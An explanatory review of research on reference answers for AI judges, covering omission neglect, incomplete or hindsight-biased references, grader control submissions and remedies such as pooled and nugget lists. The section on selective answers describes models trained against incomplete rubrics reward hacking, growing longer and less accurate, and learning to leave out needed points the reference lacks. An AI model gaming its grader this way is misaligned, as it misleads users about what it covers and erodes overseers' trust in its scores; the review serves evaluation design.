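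Most requests to a chatbot don't have a single correct answer, so a reference can only serve as an example of a good one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reference still helps a judge choose the better of two answers. It used five datasets in which people had already picked the better answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and 11 weaker models acted as judges.

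The study introduces two prompts. RefEval tells the judge to decide which answer better follows the user's request, using the reference as a fact check and as an example of a good response. RefMatch tells the judge to pick the answer more similar to the reference.

| Prompt | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Existing prompt without a reference | 72.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt without a reference | 73.7% |
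| Existing prompt with a reference added | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 79.1% |

Adding a reference to an existing prompt gained less than two points, and explaining to the judge how to use it gained about five more. Fox and colleagues similarly found that, with clinical notes, a list of facts helped only a little until the judge had to rule on each one.

The researchers report that RefEval beats the existing prompt by 6.8 points. It beats their own prompt without a reference, which is a fairer baseline, by 5.4 points. The benefit was greatest for weak judges. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the existing prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The references came from a stronger model than any of these judges, so part of the gain may come from knowledge that the weak judges lacked. In a smaller test on one dataset of deliberately misleading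 answers, references edited by people also improved leading models' judgments.

RefEval's instructions cover additions more fully than omissions. RefEval tells the judge to prefer brief answers, discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and penalize an answer that misses any requirement in the user's request. It doesn't tell the judge to check whether the answer leaves out points from the reference. A tenant who asks for "a summary of this lease" states no requirement about penalties, so a summary that omits a penalty in the lease could satisfy the instruction about requirements. The study measured agreement with human preferences, and people may also overlook omissions when they compare two answers.

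### When the judge's preferences train a model

Shi and colleagues also used the judges to train models. They first trained two small models on 60,000 reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Each small model then wrote five answers to every request and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The researchers then trained each model to favor its best answer over its worst.

Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured the results by having another model compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4's.

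| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Plus preferences judged without a reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Plus preferences judged with RefEval | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

Most of the improvement in the second stage came from preference training itself. Showing the judge a reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, and the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. The results were about as good as those from ArmoRM, a model trained to score answers.

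The quality of the references also mattered. When the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote them, Llama's final scores were 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard. The benefit of showing the references to the judge shrank to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but grew to 16.6 on Arena-Hard, so its size is hard to predict. References clearly helped both models on coding and math but helped Qwen less on creative tasks.

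These scores again come from a model's preferences between whole answers, so a higher score doesn't mean the trained models got better at including what a reader needs. A judge that favors brevity and doesn't notice when a needed clause is missing could even train a model to leave such clauses out more often.

### Checking a grader with known submissions

A developer can test whether a grader uses its reference by having it grade texts whose proper score is already known. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. Each case asks for a complete legal opinion, and the reference solutions average 7,080 words. Three models from different developers grade each opinion against the reference, and the median score is used to limit the influence of a single harsh or lenient judge.

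The researchers submitted three kinds of control text. The reference solution scored 100 out of 100, while the solution to a different case and a restatement of the case's facts both scored 0. Scores for essays by 32 models ranged from 4.81 to 76.42.

Each control rules out a different way of grading badly. The solution to another case is long, fluent and written in the right legal style, so a judge that rewarded style would score it well. The restated facts share names and details with the reference but contain no legal analysis, so a judge that rewarded shared wording would give them some credit. The reference's score shows that an answer can get full marks and that the judges don't require anything beyond the reference.

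Controls are also much cheaper than expert marking, which is inconsistent. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers graded the same law-exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

Passing these three controls is a minimum requirement. All three are extreme cases, and a judge could score them perfectly while failing to notice that an otherwise good essay omits one issue. The benchmark's scores are meant to reflect completeness along with other qualities, but the controls don't test omissions separately.

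Three further controls would come closer to doing so. They borrow from the deleted facts in Fox and colleagues' study and the altered references in Lee and colleagues'. For the tenant's lease, the full set might look like this:

| Submission | Proper score | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's reference | Full marks | The judge adds its own requirements |
| A good summary of another lease | Near zero | The judge rewards fluent legal writing |
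| The tenant's request, restated | Near zero | The judge rewards shared wording |
| The reference without the penalty clause | Lower by the weight of that clause | The judge misses omissions |
| The reference in different words | Full marks | The judge requires the same wording |
| A summary that repeats an unlikely term inserted into the reference | Full marks | The judge relies on its own beliefs |

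The fourth submission is the most direct test of omission neglect. A developer should repeat it for every vital point, because a judge that notices when the penalty is missing may still not notice when the rent rise is. The fifth tests whether the judge catches omissions only because it rejects anything unfamiliar. A person needs to check this submission carefully, since rewording the reference can easily drop a detail, and the submission would then deserve less than full marks.

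## What happens when the reference answer is itself incomplete?

An incomplete reference leads to two errors. The judge will usually pass an answer that omits the same point as the reference, because nothing in the reference prompts the judge to look for it. The judge may also mark down an answer for including a correct point that the reference lacks. Researchers have measured this second error fairly well on short factual questions, but there is much less evidence on the first, which is the one that matters for omission neglect.

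### Points needed, points listed and points given

Let *N* be the set of points the reader needs, *R* the points in the reference, and *A* the points in the answer. The true omissions are the points in *N* but not in *A*. The judge doesn't know *N*, so it reports the points in *R* but not in *A*. Three things can go wrong when *R* and *N* differ:

| Where the point appears | What the judge does |
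|---|---|
| In *N*, but in neither *R* nor *A* | Misses a real omission |
| In *N* and *A*, but not in *R* | Gives no credit for a needed point, and may penalize it |
| In *R*, but in neither *N* nor *A* | Reports an omission that doesn't matter |

The scores change accordingly:

true coverage = |*A* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

measured coverage = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

measured precision = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|

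Suppose the lawyer who wrote the lease reference forgot the 20% rent rise on renewal. The tenant needs to know six points, but the reference lists five.

| Summary | True coverage | Measured coverage | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six points | 6/6 | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| All but the rent rise | 5/6 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| All but the penalty | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| The four plain points | 4/6 | 4/5 | 4/4 |

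The summary that omits only the rent rise gets perfect scores and outscores the complete one. The summary that omits only the penalty is just as incomplete, but it scores lower on both measures because the lawyer happened to remember that clause.

Closed verdicts don't help here, since the judge can rule correctly on all five listed points and still pass the summary. The lease controls described earlier wouldn't reveal the gap either, because deleting one reference point at a time tests only the points that the lawyer remembered.

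### How complete are expert references?

The best evidence comes from clinical notes. Before building their benchmark, Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' reference notes against the matching consultation transcripts in two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. PriMock57 has recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench has simulated American outpatient visits. A model listed every discrepancy and marked as "material" any that could change the patient's care or anyone's understanding of the patient.

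| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| All discrepancies | 1,030 | 703 |
| Missing facts among them | 574 | 356 |
| Material missing facts | 310 | 185 |

Missing facts were the most common type of error in both collections, with about six material omissions per note in PriMock57 and four in ACI-Bench. An AI scribe that omitted the same facts would not be penalized when its note was compared with the reference.

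These figures probably overstate the problem. A single model did the audit with a strict rubric, and the PriMock57 notes are deliberately terse, which inflates the count of missing facts. A good note can also leave out things that came up in the consultation, so some of the missing facts were never in *N*. Fox and colleagues emphasize the number of discrepancies per note more than the 100% figure, which seems right.

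The extraction method's high recovery of human-listed facts suggests that the auditor misses few of them, but doesn't show whether it requires too many facts. It may, since for the 30 consultations the researchers wrote themselves, the human lists averaged 24 required facts and the model's lists averaged 42.

The human lists also had gaps, even though the people who wrote them had written the consultations too. When the researchers kept only the model's core facts, meaning those without which a competent clinician would call the note deficient, they found 13 that were missing from the human lists, in 7 of the 30 consultations. Most were advice about when to seek help or relevant symptoms that the patient had denied having.

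Gaps are also hard to repair. The researchers corrected the 98 reference notes, checked them, and made another round of corrections to those that failed. After about 16 to 19 edits per note, 17 notes still failed the strictest check.

### When the answer contains more than the reference

The opposite error, rejecting correct content, is easier to measure because a person can check whether a rejected answer is true. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) did this for short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. A judge compared each of 624 answers with a list of acceptable ones. It wrongly passed 5 and wrongly rejected 66, and most of the wrong rejections occurred where the list was incomplete.

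One reference gave only where a river ends, although the question asked for both its source and its end. A correct answer with both places matched this reference only in part, while an answer with only the end would have matched it fully. A grader relying on this reference could therefore mark down the correct answer or accept the incomplete one.

Nearly all the errors are correct answers marked wrong, so they don't cancel out. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact matching with the references to decide how a system should adjust its stated confidence. When the system answered only if at least 80% confident, the adjusted version gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the original and only 8 fewer wrong ones. Gaps in the references caused only part of this effect, because exact matching also rejects paraphrases. The effect was smaller and less certain on a new set of questions.

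One remedy is to give the judge facts from another source. Feng and colleagues picked out 26 answers that were wrong according to the reference-based labels but correct according to human annotators who looked up the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

The researchers then built a grader called FactForm. A model sees only the question and searches Wikipedia for relevant facts, so the answer can't influence the evidence. The judge accepts an answer that matches the reference, unless it also says something false about what the question asks. If the answer doesn't match, the judge checks it against the facts, and if those don't settle the matter, it may use its own knowledge.

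The main test used 384 new answers that people had labeled correct or incorrect. The table shows each grader's average error, giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight. It also splits the answers by whether they were correct according to the dataset's own labels, which follow the references.

| Grader | All answers | Marked wrong by the dataset | Marked correct by the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
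| Yes-or-no judge with references only | 0.112 | 0.316–0.346 (range for three reference-only judges) | 0.192 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.156 | 0.244 |

FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers the dataset had marked wrong, about 30% of which were in fact correct. On answers marked correct, simple comparison with the reference did better and cost about a quarter as much.

Without the retrieved facts, FactForm's error was 0.087, so the facts account for less than a third of the overall gain. The rest came from the structured form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge when an answer didn't match. With a different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges.

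FactForm also does little to catch omissions that the answer and the reference share, because it checks the facts only when the two don't match. That is sensible for questions with one-line answers, where a match leaves little else to check. In the lease example, however, it would accept the summary, which omits the rent rise, without checking the lease.

Search engine developers have a similar problem. They rely on people to label which passages answer a question, and no one can label every passage. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), a small model was given passages that counted as useless under the labels but that a judge considered sufficient, and it answered correctly about two thirds of the time. As the title suggests, gaps in the labels may put a better search system at a greater disadvantage because it finds more good passages that nobody labeled. A model that reads leases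 more carefully than the lawyer would have the same disadvantage.

A judge doesn't have to treat a reference so rigidly. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) tests models on fixing software problems. Showing the judge the original developers' fix hardly changed the share of correct submissions it rejected (0.3%, against 0.2% without it), while the share of incorrect submissions it passed fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. This may be easier with code, because a judge can work out whether two programs do the same thing. It is harder to tell from a five-point reference whether a sixth point is true and useful.

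### Can an incomplete reference be worse than none?

So far the gap has only failed to help the judge. It can also stop the judge from noticing something it would have caught unaided. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with records that they had deliberately made incomplete. Their motivation was partly legal, since contracts and regulations also change over time, but the main test used internet technical standards. (They also tried Indian solar-power rules, but the answer key failed their own quality checks.)

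The body that publishes these standards keeps an index of which documents have replaced which. For 48 replacements, the researchers wrote answers that cited the old document after the new one had replaced it. Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions, it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

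With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
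|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" wording, the judge raised no objection, so a developer reading its output would have seen no sign of a problem. When the researchers added a way to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 answers, but the other judges rarely or never did.

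The "no replacement recorded" column is the most relevant to reference answers because that line is true and the record misled the judges only by omission.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, though the result for Claude was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these without a record, none with the incomplete record, and 8 again with the warning. For Gemini, the counts were 6, 0 and 6. The judges seem to have disregarded the record after the warning, when they should have kept using what it did contain.

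These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that judges often overrule a false reference. Judges in that experiment did so mainly when they were already confident about the answer, and few models will be confident about whether an obscure technical standard is still current. A gap also gives a judge less reason to object, because it doesn't contradict anything the judge has learned.

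This suggests that a judge given both the full lease and the five-point reference might be less likely to notice the missing rent rise than one given only the lease. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The analogy is imperfect because the record had a line about the document in question, while the lawyer's reference doesn't mention the rent rise. The judges were also looking for an outdated citation, not a missing point.

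### References that ask for too much

A reference can also contain points that the reader doesn't need. The audit of clinical notes found such points in both collections, including 60 material statements in PriMock57 and 42 in ACI-Bench that the transcripts did not support. A judge following those references would fault a note for leaving out something that never came up.

Hindsight is a less obvious source of unneeded points in a reference answer. Suppose the landlord sells the building a year into the lease and the new owner uses an obscure clause to evict the tenant. A lawyer who writes the reference after that will probably mark the clause as vital. A summary written when the tenant signed would then lose marks for omitting it, even though few careful lawyers would have mentioned it at the time.

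The same problem could arise in medicine. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from hospital records by cutting each patient's stay at some point. The model under test is given only the record before the cut. Another model is given the whole record and writes the question, the reference answer and the grading criteria. An advantage is that the criteria reflect what the patient's doctors did next and not just one model's opinion. The researchers also require every question to be answerable from the earlier events alone, but a criterion that relies on later events could still penalize an answer that was reasonable given what the doctors knew at the time.

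Two orthopedic surgeons and two family doctors reviewed the criteria. The surgeons judged 83.1% of them relevant and added new criteria at a rate of 2.7%. The family doctors judged 94.0% relevant and added none.

Reviewers can see an irrelevant criterion on the page, but they have to think of a missing one themselves. The physicians may have overlooked gaps for the same reason that the students overlooked missing features of a car. The lawyers who reviewed criteria in the legal study described earlier also added very few, about 2%. A low rate of addition is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, or that irrelevant criteria are more common than missing ones. A better check would be to have a second expert write a list before seeing the first.

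A more direct remedy for hindsight is to restrict what the grader may use. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) describes a rubric for research proposals that allows only information available when the proposal is under evaluation, and rules out results, later citations and later discussion. The person or model that writes a reference could follow the same rule. This may be hard for a person who already knows the outcome, so it is safer to write the reference before the outcome is known.

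### Why selective answers gain the most

An incomplete reference answer is still a fairly good defense against careless omissions, but it offers no protection against a model that has learned to leave out what the reference lacks. Suppose two models each omit one of the six lease points, and the reference is missing the rent rise. The first model is careless and omits a point at random. Five times out of six, the omitted point is in the reference and the judge can catch it. The second model has learned which omissions go unpenalized, so it always omits the rent rise and the judge never catches it.

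Selecting summaries by score can produce the second kind of omission even if no one intends to hide anything. Suppose a model's summaries always contain the five listed points, but 30% of them lack the rent rise. A developer generates three summaries of each lease and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| How the judge scores | Chosen summaries that lack the rent rise |
|---|---|
| Coverage of a complete reference | 2.7% |
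| Coverage of the five-point reference, ties broken at random | 30% |
| Coverage and precision against the five-point reference | 65.7% |

With a complete reference, the chosen summary omits the rent rise only if all three summaries do, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. With the five-point reference, every summary gets the same coverage score, so selection leaves the omission rate at 30%. If the judge also measures precision against that reference, it marks the rent rise as unsupported, so a summary that omits it wins whenever there is one. At least one of the three omits it 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time, so the precision check, which was meant to catch false claims, more than doubles the rate of a harmful omission.

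As in the disclosure game with limited space, the answerer does best to show whatever looks favorable. Here the reference determines what that is, so an unlisted point takes up space without earning credit. A long answer may have room for such points anyway, but a short summary often doesn't.

A gap in the reference answer that does little harm in a one-off evaluation can do more when the same reference supplies the reward in training. The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why. It describes a system whose objective covers only some of the attributes that a person values, and the paper derives the conditions under which optimizing such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Real losses would be smaller, because the harm a lease summary can do is limited and training stops well before "indefinitely".

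Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to satisfy rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In one medical run, the grader used in training was accurate, agreeing with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of the criteria, so any remaining problem came mostly from the rubrics rather than the grader.

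The same three leading models then compared the model's answers from before and after training. They picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, their ratings on seven-point scales rose after training by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

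In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was on criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model learned to produce what the rubrics listed at the expense of what they left out, and its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This supports the general argument about gaps but doesn't show that models learn to omit needed points that aren't on the list. The unlisted qualities that suffered were accuracy and brevity, while completeness rose. The judges rating completeness had no list, and such judges are poor at noticing what is missing, so their ratings could have risen even if some unlisted points had disappeared. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting and describe their explanation as correlational. A direct test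 would delete a few points from each rubric, train on the rest, and measure how often the trained model still included the deleted points.

### Filling the gaps

The most obvious remedy is to use more than one reference. If each lawyer has a 20% chance of forgetting the rent rise, and they forget independently, two pooled references will both omit it 4% of the time and four will all omit it 0.16% of the time. Real lawyers won't forget independently, because they share the same training, and all four may skip the clause if it is in an appendix that looks like boilerplate. Pooling also collects every unneeded point that any of the lawyers included.

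The *Pyramid method* for grading summaries deals with unneeded points by weighting. As *CoverageBench* (2026) describes it, each point is weighted by the number of human reference summaries that include it. Suppose all four lawyers list the rent, the deposit and the term, and three list the repairs and the penalty. One lists the rent rise, and another lists parking, which this tenant doesn't need. The weights add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 20. In a simple version of the score, a summary that leaves out only the rent rise and parking gets 18/20. Adding either one raises it to 19/20.

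The weighting limits the harm from parking, but it treats the rent rise the same way. It measures how many experts thought of a point, which is a reasonable guide to importance when experts differ mainly in taste. But it is a poor guide for important points that are easy to overlook, which a defense against omissions most needs to catch.

The nugget method from the TREC evaluations separates the two questions. In the original version, as Pradeep and colleagues explain, assessors drew their points from documents they had judged relevant. One document was enough to put a point on the list, and the point's importance didn't depend on how many others mentioned it. In the lease example, an assessor who found the rent rise in only one place could still mark it vital.

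Current systems often combine these approaches. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to search for information, uses a set of biomedical questions with several reference answers each. It splits each reference into points, then merges the points into one list per question, with an average of about seven points per list.

A pooled list still lacks any point that is missing from all the documents and references. Limiting the list's length can also create gaps, and some automated versions of the nugget method keep only 30 points per question. *RAVine* (2025) argues that this sacrifices accuracy to save money. It raises the limit to 60, which is enough to hold all the vital points for about 95% of the questions in its test set. But longer lists also need their points graded by importance, as the tests on clinical notes showed.

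When the task has a source text, the most direct remedy is to build a second list from it without looking at either the reference or the answer. Fox and colleagues found the 13 facts missing from the human lists this way. It is also the only remedy here that could find a clause that every lawyer forgot. The model that makes the list will miss things too, so its list works better as an addition to the expert's than as a replacement. An expert could review only the points where the two lists differ, which takes much less work than writing a second reference.

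Questions without a source text need outside facts, as in FactForm. To catch shared omissions, though, the judge would have to check those facts for anything important that both texts lack, even when the answer matches the reference. Feng and colleagues did not test this extra check, which would bring back some of the open-ended searching that the reference was meant to avoid.

The models' answers can also reveal gaps in the reference. If a judge finds a claim that the reference doesn't support, it can record the claim for review instead of subtracting marks. When several models' summaries mention a 20% rent rise that the reference lacks, someone should check the lease and probably add the point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that updating an incomplete objective over time can lead to better outcomes, and updating a reference this way is a modest example. But the updates have to start early,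 because once training against the old reference has taught the models to leave out the rent rise, their summaries will no longer reveal the gap.

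## What happens when the reference is only one of many good answers?

When many answers are acceptable, a judge may treat the reference's incidental choices as requirements and mark down good answers that differ. In one experiment on news summaries, a judge that already had the article became much worse at telling correct sentences from false ones when it was also given a reference summary. That experiment tested false claims rather than omissions, but omission checks have a related problem because a good answer can reasonably leave out some of what the reference includes. There is much less evidence on whether judges favor answers that share the reference's style or come from the model that wrote it.

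### Choices the author happened to make

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collects medical questions with expert answers. One person asked whether it was harmful to put peroxide in an ear, let it bubble and flush it out with warm water, as they sometimes did. The expert recommends washing the outer ear with a cloth and suggests drops of mineral oil, baby oil, glycerin or a commercial product. The expert adds that peroxide may also help and explains how to flush the ear with water at body temperature, but never says outright whether the habit is harmful.

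Another expert might reply that the habit is usually safe if the eardrum is intact and the water is warm. That reply would be much shorter and cover few of the reference's points, but it might help the person more. The reference reflects its author's choices about content, length, order and tone, and the text doesn't show the judge which of those choices mattered.

Sometimes a developer wants an answer to match the reference's wording, order and examples. A judge prompt in *AI University* (2025) rewards answers that match a professor's in these ways, which makes sense for a tool meant to imitate that professor.

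Even a narrow task can have several good answers. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o had edited a sentence differently from the reference. Two model judges compared the versions, and people decided where the judges disagreed. The model's version was better in 36% of cases and equally valid in 38%, so a grader that required a match with the reference would have wrongly rejected roughly three quarters of these corrections.

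### A reference summary beside the article

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* has the most direct experiment. It used FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people had labeled each sentence as factually correct or not. The human-written summary that came with each article served as the reference. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 summaries containing 320 flawed sentences and 312 correct ones.

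| What the judge saw beside the summary | Flawed sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article improved its balanced accuracy a great deal, entirely because the judge flagged fewer correct sentences. Adding the reference undid about three quarters of that gain. The judge caught more of the flawed sentences, but its false alarms more than doubled. With the reference alone, the judge did no better than with neither.

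This is probably because acceptable summaries select different facts. Suppose a lease summary correctly states that the tenant may keep a cat, but the lawyer's reference has nothing about pets. A judge that looks for support in the reference will find none and report an error.

It is less clear why the judge did this even though it had the article. The researchers suggest that it relied on comparing the two short summaries because that was easier than finding the relevant passage in the article, but they didn't test this interpretation. They also didn't vary the instructions for using the reference, and those instructions made a large difference in Shi and colleagues' study. A judge told to check facts only against the article might have done better.

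The result held up in two further runs, with balanced accuracy between 0.618 and 0.627 for the article and reference together. But it comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. The judge also complained unusually often, partly because the researchers counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three runs. A small model then matched each complaint to a sentence, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The researchers, who work at a company called Hosho, recorded their predictions about the reference before running those conditions, but in a private repository that outsiders can't check.

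The same researchers found the opposite on HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. As mentioned earlier, a reference answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy on this test from 0.645 to 0.919. A passage containing the relevant facts raised it only to 0.852, and adding the reference raised it by another 0.051.

Since the correct answers repeated the reference, the share of false answers caught is a fairer measure, and the judge caught only slightly more with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%). In the 0.645 baseline, the judge saw the question and the answer. When the researchers removed the question, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and the share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 54% to 20%. They suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and use it as a reference, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so this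 is uncertain. If they are right, removing the reference from an open-ended task doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge may still compare the answer with just one of the acceptable answers.

The researchers advise against supplying a reference as evidence on open-ended tasks. That seems sensible for checking facts against a source, but it goes too far as a general rule. Shi and colleagues found that references helped judges choose between answers to open-ended requests. Yim and colleagues found that one expert answer raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and dermatologists' ratings from 0.18 to 0.42. The judges in both studies had no source text to neglect in favor of the reference.

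### The same problem in omission checks

The FRANK experiment provides no evidence about whether a reference helps a judge notice omissions, because the judge looked for false sentences and the labels don't record missing content. The judge went through the summary and flagged sentences that the reference lacked. Coverage comparison instead goes through the reference and ignores anything extra in the answer, so the sentence about the cat would not cause a false alarm.

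However, differences in selection also affect coverage, because good answers that select different facts will each lack some of the others' points. Suppose the lawyer's reference contains the six points that the tenant needs, plus the rules on parking and subletting. One model's summary has the six points plus the rules on pets and overnight guests. Another model's summary has everything in the lawyer's reference except the early-departure penalty.

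| Summary | Coverage of the reference | Precision against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The six needed points, pets and guests | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| The reference without the penalty | 7/8 | 7/7 |

The second summary scores higher on both measures even though it is the only one that omits something the tenant needs. Measuring precision against the lease itself would make the two summaries equal on that score, since everything in both is true, but the worse summary would still score higher on coverage.

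This suggests checking what the answer says against the source and what it leaves out against the reference, in separate calls. In the FRANK experiment, the judge with only the article was the most accurate at checking what the answer says, and checking for omissions doesn't require the article. But the omission check still needs a way to distinguish details the answer must include, such as the penalty, from those it can leave out, such as the parking rules.

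### Style and authorship

Many judges see the whole reference instead of a list of points, so they might also favor answers that match its length or wording. A clean test would have a judge score the same answers twice, using references with the same content but different styles. No such test seems to exist, and the indirect evidence is limited.

Yim and colleagues come closest. They used questions about wounds, each with three answers from medical professionals. They had GPT-4o grade one of the three against the other two, and also grade its own answers against all three. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

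| Grader | Professionals' answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Human experts, English | 0.975 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.661 |

The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers, while the human experts preferred the professionals'. If the judge had simply favored the style of the references, it should have preferred the professionals' answers, since professionals also wrote the references. Shared wording might explain part of the result in Chinese, where GPT-4o's answers scored 0.50 on a measure of word sequences shared with the references and the professionals' scored 0.23. In English the two were almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.44.

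Other explanations are at least as plausible. GPT-4o was grading its own answers and may have favored them. The scale also gave full marks only to complete answers, and the professionals were sometimes very brief. One of them told a patient with a swollen wound only that it was probably infected and that urgent care could provide antibiotics. GPT-4o may have marked such replies down for real gaps that the human experts tolerated.

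The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the professionals' answers had two. The experts' figure for the professionals is the share of colleagues' answers the experts found acceptable, which may not be comparable with their ratings of GPT-4o.

Asking a capable judge to reward resemblance to the reference can make its judgments worse. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human choices 84.6% of the time when asked which answer was more similar to the reference, compared with 86.8% when given their prompt without a reference.

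There is even less evidence on whether a reference favors answers from the model family that wrote it. Shi and colleagues found that references from each of five leading models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, improved the judges' accuracy. But they didn't report whether each reference gave an advantage to answers from its own model family.

Judges seem to favor answers from their own model families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) held the answering model fixed and compared how much support it received from different judges. Every family tested got significantly more support from its own judge than from the others. Controlling for the probability that the judge's own model assigned to the answer's text reduced the effect by 61%, so much of the preference may be for familiar text. A reference from the same family might make such text seem even more standard, but that is speculation.

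Tests written by a model can also favor that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate all the texts into English. A separate metric scored the translations without a reference. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When each model also acted as the judge, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. The study tested model-written source texts rather than reference answers, and it used languages in which models write repetitively.

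van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, had GPT-4o write both the questions and the reference answers for a test of systems that answer from documents. The resulting rankings of five models often disagreed with rankings from human-written tests. The researchers mention a bias toward certain models' styles as one possible reason. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that ignore the reference, so the style of the references can't be the whole explanation.

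These worries seem smaller when a question has one short answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little sign that a judge favored its own answers when it also had the correct answer. However, its main measure counted a case of favoritism only if every other judge rejected the answer, so it could have missed a milder preference.

A developer can measure authorship bias by adapting the method in *Who Judges Matters*. The developer keeps the answers and the judge the same, changes only who wrote the reference, and checks whether models from the reference author's family score higher. The references need to contain the same points, or differences in content will also affect the scores. References raised agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4% in Shi and colleagues' study, but agreement can't replace this test because a shared reference could bias all the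 judges in the same way.

### Required and optional points

Splitting the reference into points removes its order, its tone and most of its length, but keeps the author's choice of what to include and can keep some of the style. In *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), a model splits references into weighted points, and denser references produce shorter, finer-grained points. If a lawyer described parking in four detailed sentences and the penalty in one, a similar method might produce four points about parking. Unless the weights corrected for this, parking would count for more than the penalty just because the lawyer wrote more about it.

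Marking each point as required or optional, as Pradeep and colleagues do with their vital and okay points, deals with selection more directly. Scoring only the required points gives the first lease summary above 6/6 and the second 5/6, which ranks them correctly.

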